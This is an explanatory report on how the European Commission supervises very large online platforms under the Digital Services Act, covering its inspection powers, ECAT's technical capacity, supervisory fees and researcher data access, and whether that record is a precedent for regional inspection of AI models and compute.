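# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Digital Services Act audits as a precedent for regional inspection of AI

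## What regional technical inspection means and how the EU came to supervise large platforms

Since 2023 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has supervised the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The law obliges companies such as Meta, TikTok and Amazon to examine and reduce the harm their services may do. They must also pay private firms for yearly audits and send the results to the Commission, which has its own technical unit and legal powers to demand data and explanations. People who want a regional body to inspect artificial intelligence can cite this as a precedent, because the Commission acts for a group of states and examines complicated software that mostly belongs to companies from outside the group. How good a precedent it is depends on what the supervision involves and how closely an AI model resembles a social network or an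 online shop.

### Inspection, reporting, audit and certification

Technical inspection means that a public authority examines a system directly instead of relying only on what the owner says about it. To inspect a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees, officials might read its code, query the company's databases, or run test accounts and record what appears on the screen.

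Reporting is weaker than inspection: the company describes its own system, the risks and its countermeasures, and the authority reads the description. Under the DSA, an audit is a check of the company's compliance by an outside firm. The auditor may look as closely as an inspector would, but the company it examines is also its client. In certification, a body attests that a product or process met a fixed standard at the time of the check, and others then rely on the certificate instead of checking again.

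Terminology in the field is loose. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, applies "algorithmic auditing" to nearly everything from a check of governance documents to an examination of a system's inner workings, whether a hired firm or a regulator does it. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes a "bias audit", a narrow test for bias, from a "regulatory inspection", a broad check of compliance with rules or norms that needs several tools. For a precedent in public inspection, who examines the system and who pays matter at least as much as the breadth of the examination.

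Tests alone do not make an inspection. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), written mainly for the British regulator Ofcom, the regulator also needs the company's policies and an account of its internal processes, which means documents and interviews with staff. For the technical part the institute lists six methods, and they differ in how much help they need from the company:

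- A code audit needs the most. It shows what a system aims to optimise, but the codebases are so large that individual engineers rarely understand all the parts, and the effects on users are hard to see from code.
- An audit through a programming interface draws data in bulk. The public interfaces may not supply what a regulator wants, though a regulator with the right powers could compel a platform to build a special one.
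- User surveys, automatic collection of web pages ("scraping"), programs that pose as users ("sock puppets") and recordings by volunteers all work largely from outside. They have their own weaknesses: a sock puppet is only a stand-in for a person, and a scraper can break when the site changes its layout.

An authority can therefore be good at the outside methods but have no access to the code, or have all the legal powers but lack the skilled staff to use them.

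A regional inspectorate is a body shared by several states that inspects firms or facilities in their region, alone or alongside a global inspectorate. The established examples inspect nuclear material. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), or Euratom Treaty, requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nobody in the member states diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The Commission's inspectors check operators' accounts of the material and the physical stock, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet*. Brazil and Argentina share a second regional inspectorate, ABACC, whose inspectors check nuclear material in both countries.

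### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA covers many kinds of online services, including marketplaces, social networks, app stores and travel platforms (European Commission, *The Digital Services Act*). It applies to any service offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Most services have fairly light duties and answer to national authorities.

The strictest duties fall on very large platforms, a term that here includes search engines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the threshold in Article 33 at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must also designate the service in a formal decision, and can use the provider's own user count or any other information it has. The strictest duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. If a service stays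 below the threshold for a full year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025.

In November 2026 the European Commission's list of designated services had 28 current entries. They ranged from YouTube, with about 417 million monthly users, to services just above the threshold for designation, such as the gaming platform Roblox. In *Digital Services Act*, a running summary of the law, the law professor Steve Peers (2026) counts nearly half of the companies as non-American. Several are Chinese, and a few are European.

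Every very large platform must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 34 names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

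The assessment must consider how the platform itself contributes to the risks, including through its recommender systems, content moderation and ad selection. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the service's design or algorithms. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and provide them on request.

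The law does not define systemic risk beyond this list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that earlier critics objected to the open list because it lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what the term means. It also makes inspection harder in practice, because inspectors need a standard for judging what they find.

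A recent case shows how Articles 34 and 35 fit together. The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), the Commission says that Meta named such advertisements as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and that the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the findings, which are not final, and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's assessments disclosed the problem, but the Commission had to investigate to form a view on whether the countermeasures were adequate.

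### The Commission as supervisor

Under the ordinary rule of the DSA, the member state where a company has its main EU establishment supervises it. Ireland is that state for 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list, so the ordinary rule would have left one national regulator in charge of most of them. The European Parliament and Council instead gave the Commission exclusive power, under Article 56, to enforce the special duties of very large platforms. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the expertise for the job, and other articles let it demand information, question staff and enter premises.

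A case usually begins with a request for information. The Commission may then open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. Some cases end when the company offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. Others end in a decision that the company has broken the law, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year.

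These are the main steps from the adoption of the law to the end of 2026, most of them from the European Commission's list:

- October and November 2022: The European Parliament and Council adopt the DSA on 19 October, and it enters into force on 16 November.
- April 2023: The Commission launches the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), its technical unit for platform algorithms, and designates the first 19 services.
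- December 2023: The Commission opens its first formal proceedings, against X, formerly Twitter.
- February 2024: The DSA begins to apply to online intermediaries of every size.
- July and August 2024: X receives the first preliminary findings, and TikTok gives the first binding commitments.
- December 2025: The Commission imposes the first fine, €120 million on X.
- May and July 2026: It fines two online marketplaces, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).
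- August 2026: It designates ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.
- 30 November and 3 December 2026: It accepts commitments from Meta on the reporting of illegal content, and three days later issues the preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

By early December 2026, the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to *Soziale Medien*, a German news report from inSüdthüringen. It had fined three companies a total of €870 million. Critics call this hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services more than penalties.

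### The argument from precedent

The argument starts from this record and concludes that a regional body could inspect AI models and compute, meaning the processing power, supplied by chips in data centres, that trains and runs them. It needs four premises:

1. A regional public body can build enough technical skill to examine complex algorithms.
2. It can compel access to systems run by firms based elsewhere.
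3. Mandatory audits by private firms can carry part of the load.
4. AI models and compute resemble platforms in the respects that made these tools work.

The argument fails without the fourth premise, because even a perfect record with platforms would then be little evidence about AI. That premise might also be true for models but false for compute. The argument could still work without the third premise, because a public inspectorate with a larger staff might manage without private auditors.

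The relevant evidence for the first premise is work that the public body did itself. *About ECAT* (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2026) lists inspections of algorithmic systems and technical tests among the centre's activities, but a list of activities is weak evidence of ability. Better evidence would be a finding about how an algorithm behaves that the Commission's own staff reached from code, internal data or experiments, and that then withstood the company's objections and a court's review. The premise would look weaker if the successful cases relied on faults that any careful user could see on the screen, or if the Commission always had to send the difficult analysis to contractors.

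The second premise is about compulsion, so voluntary cooperation is weak evidence for it. The premise gains support if a company headquartered in the United States or China hands over internal data it would rather have kept, while the data are still useful. Refusals and late or partial answers would count against it, as would a home government that retaliates until the EU stops asking. These companies also have subsidiaries and tens of millions of users in the EU. If access depends on that, the premise may hold for the EU but not for a group of states whose market a company could afford to leave.

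The DSA supplies a natural test of the third premise. Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Where the Commission later found a breach, one can check whether the auditor had noticed it. Auditors who ran their own tests and reported faults that nobody else had reported would be good evidence for the premise. Positive opinions on duties that the Commission then found the platform had neglected would be evidence against it, as would frequent disclaimers of opinion, in which an auditor declines to reach a conclusion on a duty.

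The fourth premise compares platforms with AI models, which EU law already treats differently. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the DSA selects platforms by their reach, while the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, selects models by their capabilities, which it presumes to be high when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). They add that more efficient training methods have already put this threshold in doubt. The difference matters for inspection because platforms do harm through their users, while a model might be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, when there is no public service to test and no user count to trigger supervision. But some AI products now reach the public much as platforms do, and ChatGPT's designation will show whether the same duties and methods work on one of them.

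Compute is further from anything the DSA covers. An inspector can in principle visit a data centre and count its chips, which is closer to nuclear inspection than to studying a recommender system. But the data centre may be outside the region, and a chip count does not show what the chips are computing. The DSA would be a stronger precedent if powers like those it grants over premises, records and explanations were enough to find that out. It offers little on this point if inspectors would need measuring instruments that no platform supervisor has ever needed.

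## The legal powers to demand data, explanations and entry to premises

Five articles of the DSA let the Commission examine the internal workings of a very large platform. Their powers range from requesting data (Article 40) to searching a company's offices and databases (Articles 69 and 72). The Commission can use most of them before it opens formal proceedings, on its own initiative or after a national regulator reports a suspicion. However, the more intrusive powers do not always carry higher penalties, and a company that refuses to open its database may face a lower penalty than one that ignores a formal question.

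### Data, explanations and interviews

Article 40(1) of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) entitles the Commission and the national regulator of the country where a platform has its EU base to demand data from the platform. They must give reasons and set a reasonable deadline, and the data must be necessary for checking compliance with the DSA, but they do not have to suspect a breach. Under Article 40(3), the company must also explain, on request, the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems, including recommender systems. Testing is an important inclusion because platforms routinely try out changes on a sample of users, and the results show what the company knew about a change before releasing it.

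The authorities may use data obtained under Article 40 only to check compliance with the DSA, and must take account of trade secrets, personal data and the security of the service. The law sets no separate fine for refusing a request, but Article 40 is one of the duties of a very large platform, so the Commission can treat a refusal as a breach of the DSA and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This is slow because the Commission must first send preliminary findings and give the company at least 14 days to reply.

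Article 67 covers requests for information. A simple request states its purpose and a deadline, and the company can be fined up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Article 74 sets no fine for leaving a simple request unanswered. The Commission can fine a company for not answering only if it made the request by formal decision, which the company can challenge at the Court of Justice of the EU. That fine is also up to 1%, and the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company answers. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be a €1 billion fine plus nearly €14 million a day.

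The Commission can send the same requests to other businesses that may have information about a suspected breach. Article 67 expressly includes the firms that audit the platforms, so the Commission can ask an auditor how it reached its opinion.

Under Article 68, the Commission may interview anyone who consents and may record the conversation. A former engineer could be a valuable witness, but the law sets no penalty for declining an interview. Officials have to go to the company to question unwilling staff.

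### Entry to premises

During an on-site inspection under Article 69, officials may enter any premises, land or vehicle of the company, examine and copy records in any medium, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. They may also question any member of staff and demand access to, and explanations of, the company's IT systems and algorithms. Outside experts and national regulators may accompany them. The company must submit if the Commission has ordered the inspection by formal decision, and refusal carries a fine of up to 1% of turnover plus the daily penalty.

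The Commission has no police, so if a company refuses entry, the member state must help, using its police where necessary and as far as national law allows. Some countries require a judge's permission to use the police in this way. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision was lawful.

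The power to force entry stops at the EU's border, which limits a regional body's ability to compel access to systems run from elsewhere. Article 69 gives the Commission no way to enter an office in California or Beijing if the company refuses. An inspection in Dublin might still reach systems on another continent if someone in the building can log in to them, because the right of access covers IT systems and algorithms as well as paper records. That is an interpretation of the text, though, and a company with a lot to hide could deny its European staff such access.

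The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), which sets out the practical details, covers a situation any inspectorate would face, in which an engineer frankly explains to officials how a system works but has no authority to speak for the company. The company then gets a copy of the recording and a deadline for corrections. The original answer stays on file beside the correction, and the company risks a fine if it leaves a wrong answer uncorrected.

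### Databases, retention orders and outside experts

When the Commission requests information, the company prepares the answer. Under Article 72, the Commission can instead order the company to give it access to databases and algorithms and to explain them. According to the Commission's implementing regulation, officials may search the databases with their own queries. The regulation defines a database as any relevant data the company has, even if scattered over many systems. The Commission can also specify the technical interface, including one that supplies data in bulk or in real time. This is arguably more intrusive than an office visit, because a data connection can stay open after a visit would have ended.

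Article 72 also allows the Commission to issue retention orders, which specify the documents a company must keep and for how long. The Commission can extend that period. Companies often change their recommender systems, so without an order, the version that served users during an election might be gone by the time anyone asks to see it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts and auditors to help with this work. In choosing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the platform, and whether they had contracts with it in the previous 24 months. These auditors work for the Commission, unlike the firms that carry out the yearly audits, which the platforms pay for. A regional inspectorate that distrusted company-funded audits could copy this arrangement alone.

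The penalty for disobeying an order under Article 72 is weak. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, but Article 76, which lists what the Commission may enforce with daily penalties, leaves these orders out. A rich company with something to hide may find a single fine cheaper than opening its database. The Commission can instead demand the same material as information under Article 67, where daily penalties do apply, although an answer to a question gives it less than live access would. It can also pursue the refusal as a breach of Article 40 and attach daily penalties to the final decision, but that decision may come years later.

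### Which powers the Commission has used

The publicly recorded uses of these powers are mostly requests for information and retention orders. On 5 December 2024, during the dispute over TikTok's part in Romania's presidential election, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on the risks its service might pose to elections, including internal documents on the design and functioning of its recommender system. The order covered national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025.

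The Commission made a broader set of demands of X on 17 January 2025. It ordered the company to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of the year. It also asked for documentation of the existing system and recent changes by 15 February, and for access to some of X's commercial programming interfaces so that officials could directly study content moderation and how posts spread. In January 2026 it extended the retention period to the end of 2026 and added documents about Grok, the chatbot built into X.

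An inspector of recommender systems would want that material, and the Commission demanded it from companies headquartered outside the EU. But the Commission has published little about what it received. The demands are good evidence that a regional body is willing to ask, but much weaker evidence that it gets complete answers in time to use them.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any inspection of premises under Article 69 by December 2026, though some may have taken place. Article 80 requires it to publish its decisions on fines, commitments and emergency measures, but not its decisions to inspect. ECAT lists inspections among its activities, but these need not involve entering a building. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the case against X, found the enforcement process largely opaque because few legal documents on the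 methods, sources and results of investigations are public. Until the Commission reports an inspection, Article 69 is best treated as an unused power. Even so, companies may have more reason to answer officials' letters if they know those officials could enter their premises.

### A worked example: does a recommender system promote harmful videos to minors?

Suppose the Commission suspects that a video platform recommends videos about extreme dieting to users under 18. It could proceed roughly like this:

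1. **Preserve the evidence.** The first formal question will alert the company, so a retention order (Article 72) should go out with it or before it. The order would cover versions of the ranking software, logs of what users saw, and the results of past tests.
2. **Settle who counts as a minor and what counts as a dieting video.** Many children enter a false date of birth, so the stated age is unreliable. A request for information (Article 67) can establish whether the company estimates age in some other way, how it labels videos, and what its own research has found.
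3. **Get an explanation of the system.** Under Article 40(3) the company must describe how the system ranks videos and how it tested the system. Officials would want to know what the software tries to maximise (viewing time, for example) and whether age is one of its inputs.
4. **Look from outside.** Officials can run sock puppets that pose as 13-year-olds. This needs no special power, but it does not show how many real teenagers have the same experience.
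5. **Measure real exposure.** With access to the database (Article 72), officials can count what the system recommended to actual minors.
6. **Separate the software's effect from the users' tastes.** The best evidence is an A/B test, in which the company shows two versions of the service to randomly chosen groups. The Commission can demand existing results under Article 40(1) or Article 72.
7. **Resolve contradictions.** If the data do not fit the explanation, officials can invite engineers to an interview (Article 68) or question them during an inspection (Article 69).

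Steps 5 and 6 carry most of the weight. A simple measure for step 5 is the share of dieting videos among recommended videos, divided by their share in a comparison feed. The DSA obliges very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and that feed can serve as the comparison. If dieting videos make up 6% of what the system recommends to minors and 2% of the unprofiled feed, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 3 for adults too would mean that the system promotes such videos to everybody. If the adults' ratio were 1, something about the system would be affecting minors in particular. (The numbers are invented.)

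Even a ratio of 3 does not prove that the software is the cause. Teenagers who switch to the unprofiled feed probably differ from those who do not, and a teenager who keeps watching dieting videos will get more of them from almost any personalised system. A randomised A/B test avoids both problems because chance alone decides who gets which version.

The company may never have run the test inspectors need. Article 72 covers access and explanations, and lets the Commission take "necessary actions" to monitor compliance. It is unclear whether that includes ordering a new experiment on live users. If it does not, inspectors depend on experiments the company ran for its own purposes, and few companies have a commercial reason to find out how much harm a feature does.

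Even a clear result would not establish whether the company's measures against the risk were reasonable. The Commission would have to give the company access to its file, and could base its decision only on objections the company had been able to answer.

### Public data for outside researchers

Article 40 also lets researchers outside government study the platforms. They can use two routes, one for public data and one for internal data.

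The public-data route, Article 40(12), has existed since 2023. It gives researchers bulk access to what any visitor can see on the site, which makes large studies possible. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks. They do not need a university post, so charities can apply. The platform decides on each application, and most of the problems have started with these decisions. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, point out that blocking automated access severely limits research even when every post is public.

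On 24 October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta (for Facebook and Instagram) and TikTok. In its view, both companies had set up burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. This hampers research into questions such as whether minors see illegal or harmful content. Meta denied any breach. TikTok replied that the demand to loosen its safeguards conflicted with EU data protection law. Preliminary findings do not establish a breach, and TikTok's objection has some basis, because a public post can still contain personal data.

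The Commission first fined X in December 2025, partly for similar obstacles. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the Commission found X's first remedies inadequate and accepted a revised set on 15 July 2026. X must process applications faster, give researchers free access to generous volumes of data through its programming interface, and state in its terms of service that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. Samuel doubts that the promises will last and notes that few details have been published. None of the earlier applications to X in a tracker kept by researchers had led to direct access.

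Researchers can also go to court themselves. On 17 February 2026 a court in Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, access to public data until 30 June for research before the Hungarian elections. According to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), the ruling confirms that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, and that they can sue in the country where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to ask for urgent relief. If a group of states copied this part of the DSA, researchers could enforce it even when the group's own inspectors lacked the time or political backing to act.

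### Internal data for vetted researchers

Researchers could not request internal data under Article 40(4) until late October 2025, after the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) had set the procedure. They can now ask for much of what an inspector would want: what individual users saw and did, the data that personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests, and records of changes to moderation systems. They also face stricter checks. They must belong to a research organisation, and the national regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base must approve them for one specific project.

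An application goes through these steps:

- The platform publishes a catalogue of the data it holds. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that are not in it.
- The researchers apply through a central website. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it will not, and can take longer in justified cases.
- The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Commercial interests do not justify an outright refusal, though they can lead to stricter conditions.
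- A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator need not take part, and the mediator cannot impose a result.
- The regulator decides how researchers get access. For sensitive data it can require a secure environment, in which they analyse the data but cannot take them away.

If every stage takes its full time, nearly eight months pass between the application and the end of mediation.

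*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) shows how the checks work in practice by recounting a rejected application. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for internal material such as reported content and the guidelines for enforcing community standards. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including data security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data.

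One failure in Goanta and Iamnitchi's application was that the proof that they worked at universities was not in an official language of the authority that decided. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply. But the Dutch assessment was only advisory, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decided under Irish law because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. They do not object to strict checks on such sensitive data, and partly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had issued guidance.

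Demand has been much lower than the regulators expected. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) surveyed prospective applicants before the route opened. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 of them planned to apply within the first year and expected to make 602 requests in all. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the route opened. People tend to overstate their plans in surveys, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest that the paperwork put many researchers off.

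The applications that did arrive had not led to any data. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. It reports on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any applications, though applicants had often answered several rounds of questions. Weller also found the platforms' data catalogues superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to request.

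The delay arose in the public authorities' own vetting, most of which falls to one national regulator with limited staff, and not from resistance by the platforms. The law firm Matheson, in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, noted in 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data for a vetted researcher, so the companies based in Ireland had no such request to refuse. The vetted route therefore doesn't yet show whether a regional body can compel access. The delay is still a reason not to rely on academics for technical depth early on, because for more than ten months after the route opened they had no internal data from it to analyse.

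## The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency as in-house technical capacity

A company can answer every question the Commission asks and still reveal little if officials do not know what to ask. The Commission needs people who understand how a recommender system works, which records it produces and which of the company's experiments would resolve a disputed point. It set up ECAT to supply that knowledge. ECAT's track record is therefore the most direct evidence on the first premise, that a regional public body can build enough technical skill to examine complex algorithms.

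### What counts as in-house capacity

An authority has in-house technical capacity if it employs people who can examine a system themselves and who stay when the case is over. It can also get technical work from outsiders, but on different terms:

- Consultants work to a contract. They can start quickly and may have skills that the authority needs only once. But what they learn leaves with them unless someone in the authority can absorb it, and they may want the platforms as clients.
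- Academics choose their own questions and want to publish the answers. They cost the authority little, but it cannot direct them, and the slow start of the vetted-researcher route shows how long they may wait for internal data.
- The yearly auditors see a lot of internal material, but they work for the platform and examine what their contract with it covers.

Even an authority that buys most of its analysis needs some in-house technical skill. Without engineers of its own, it will struggle to use any of these outsiders, because it cannot write a good technical contract or tell a careful audit from a superficial one. The Commission never planned to do everything itself, and its early description of the centre, *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)*, promised both in-house and external knowledge.

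### ECAT's position, staff and budget

ECAT opened in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to LifeWatch ERIC's *The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency inaugurated in Seville*. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), a different department, enforces the DSA and can ask ECAT for help. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), in a JRC leaflet, describe ECAT as contributing expertise to a supervisory role that is exclusively the Commission's. ECAT does not open proceedings, decide that a company has broken the law or impose fines.

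Ten researchers were to move to the new centre from AI Watch, an artificial intelligence observatory at the JRC's Seville site, and the JRC planned to recruit about twenty more, according to Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*. Most of the jobs were in Seville, with smaller groups in Brussels and Ispra, Italy. A reporter who visited in late 2024 for FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* found 35 full-time staff.

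According to the launch announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *European Commission launches European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, ECAT would have a mix of data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers. ECAT also takes researchers on loan from national governments. It asks for at least three years of research experience and prefers a doctorate, ideally focused on designing and auditing algorithms.

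The DSA enforcement team in DG CONNECT is separate from ECAT and has grown much faster. It had 29 members in March 2023 and 69 by that December, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the first of a yearly series on the cost of enforcement. The table below adds figures from the 2025 and 2026 editions and a forecast from the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025). Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents (working time converted into full-time jobs) and cover only the supervision of very large platforms and closely related tasks.

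| Period | Enforcement staff (full-time equivalents) | Cost of those staff | Payments to the JRC | Outside service contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 – Dec 2023 | 36 | €7.4m | €15.0m (two agreements) | not itemised |
| 2024 | 81 | €12.6m | €7m (for ECAT) | €13.9m (ten contracts) |
| 2025 | 138 | €21.2m | €1m (for ECAT) | €3.5m (nine contracts) |
| 2026 (forecast) | 270 | €34.8m | not itemised | not itemised |

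The staff counts appear to exclude ECAT's staff, because DG CONNECT pays for ECAT's work under an agreement with the JRC and lists it as a separate cost. The Commission does not explain why that payment fell from €7 million to €1 million. The €1 million can hardly be ECAT's whole budget unless the centre has shrunk a great deal, because 35 people would have cost about €4.4 million at the Commission's average cost for contract staff in 2025. The JRC may be paying the rest from its own funds. ECAT's total budget is therefore unclear, and the drop in the payment is poor evidence that the Commission has lost interest in the centre.

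The spending on contractors bears more directly on the first premise. In 2024 the Commission spent almost twice as much on outside service contracts as on ECAT, for work that included monitoring compliance, gathering evidence and managing election risks. The contracts for 2025 covered the transparency of recommender systems, ECAT's own speciality. Some of this work may have been routine collection that a small research team should not be doing, and the totals are not enough to tell who did the difficult analysis. Still, spending on this scale makes it hard to describe DSA supervision as the work of an in-house team with occasional outside help.

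The Commission has also drawn on technical expertise elsewhere in the public sector. DG CONNECT has had its own unit for technological and economic expertise since it reorganised in 2023, and has recruited data scientists directly. In 2025 it paid the EU's Intellectual Property Office €5 million for expertise on matters such as infringements on online platforms, five times what it paid for ECAT that year. A regional inspectorate without comparable agencies to draw on would have to recruit more people or buy more help.

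### How the platforms pay for their supervision

Under Article 43 of the DSA, the Commission charges very large platforms a yearly fee for their supervision and reserves the money for that purpose. Unlike a company that hires an auditor, a platform cannot choose its supervisor or negotiate the fee.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year. It adds any deficit, or subtracts any surplus, from the latest year for which it has final accounts.
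2. It divides the total among the designated services. A service with more monthly users in the EU pays more, and one that the Commission designated partway through the year pays less.
3. It applies a ceiling of 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the preceding year, as the European Commission (2023) explained when it introduced the detailed rules.

As a hypothetical example, suppose supervision will cost €50 million and one service's share, based on user numbers, is a tenth of that, or €5 million. If its provider runs no other designated service and made a worldwide profit of €4 billion, the ceiling reduces the fee to €2 million. A provider that made a loss would owe nothing, however many users it had, so the fee only partly reflects how much work it takes to supervise a service.

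The Commission charged €45.2 million in fees in 2023, €58.2 million in 2024 and €54.8 million in 2025, each time for the following year's work. Meta put its fee for 2024 at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). These are small sums for companies of that size, and so far the Commission has had more trouble filling posts than raising money. In 2025 it spent €15.7 million less than it had collected for the year. About half of that was staff funding left unspent because new recruits arrived later than planned.

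The companies have nevertheless fought the fee in court, mainly over how to count users. Platforms report their own user numbers, but they count in different ways and some treat the details as confidential. For the first fees, the Commission therefore estimated every service's users with a common method, based on data from the outside firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's bill. TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the companies' reported numbers and had no legal basis for setting a method in this way.

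On 10 September 2025, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court rejected the first objection and upheld the second. The court held that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' counts were comparable, and that it needed only their relative sizes to divide the fee. But the counting method is an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act. Delegated acts are secondary legislation on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. Meta won a parallel case on the same day.

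The court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in force until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. It found no fault with the duty to pay, and feared that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to fund its supervision. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission appealed against both judgments. The appeals postponed the start of the 12 months. By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fee were pending, brought by the providers of Facebook, TikTok, Google's services, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), several of these companies also object to the use of the whole group's profit in calculating the fee.

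The companies have kept paying the fee while they sue. All of them paid on time in 2025, and the only late payment the year before was Meta's, which arrived about a week late, with interest. A fee on the inspected companies can evidently fund a regional supervisor through years of litigation, at least where a court lets the fees stand in the meantime. Another group of states could avoid this dispute by writing the whole fee formula into law before charging anyone.

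### Inspections, research and networking

The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026) divides the centre's activities into investigations of platforms, research, and contact with other experts. Besides the inspections and technical tests already mentioned, the investigations include advice on how regulators and researchers can get data securely. According to IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023), the Commission said when ECAT opened that it would analyse companies' transparency reports and risk assessments, and inspect their systems whenever the Commission required it. ECAT therefore does not choose which platforms to inspect.

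Much of the research is public, which makes it easier to judge. The most useful piece for a future inspectorate is probably a review of methods, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025). It covers study designs from the published literature on auditing algorithms, where a study design is a structured plan for investigating the risks that arise from the use, design or functioning of a service's algorithms. The review groups these designs by objective, following the stages of risk management under the DSA, and identifies the main steps and good practice.

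Grouping methods by objective suits inspectors, who usually begin with a legal question and have to find a method for answering it. The Ada Lovelace Institute instead lists six methods by technique, but the same technique may work well for one question and badly for another. In the earlier example of dieting videos, inspectors could use test accounts to establish that the risk exists, but not how many real minors it reaches. If the platform then added a filter, they would need to compare minors who have the filter with similar minors who do not to find out whether it works. Simply comparing exposure before and after the filter's introduction could mislead them if the platform changed something else in the same month.

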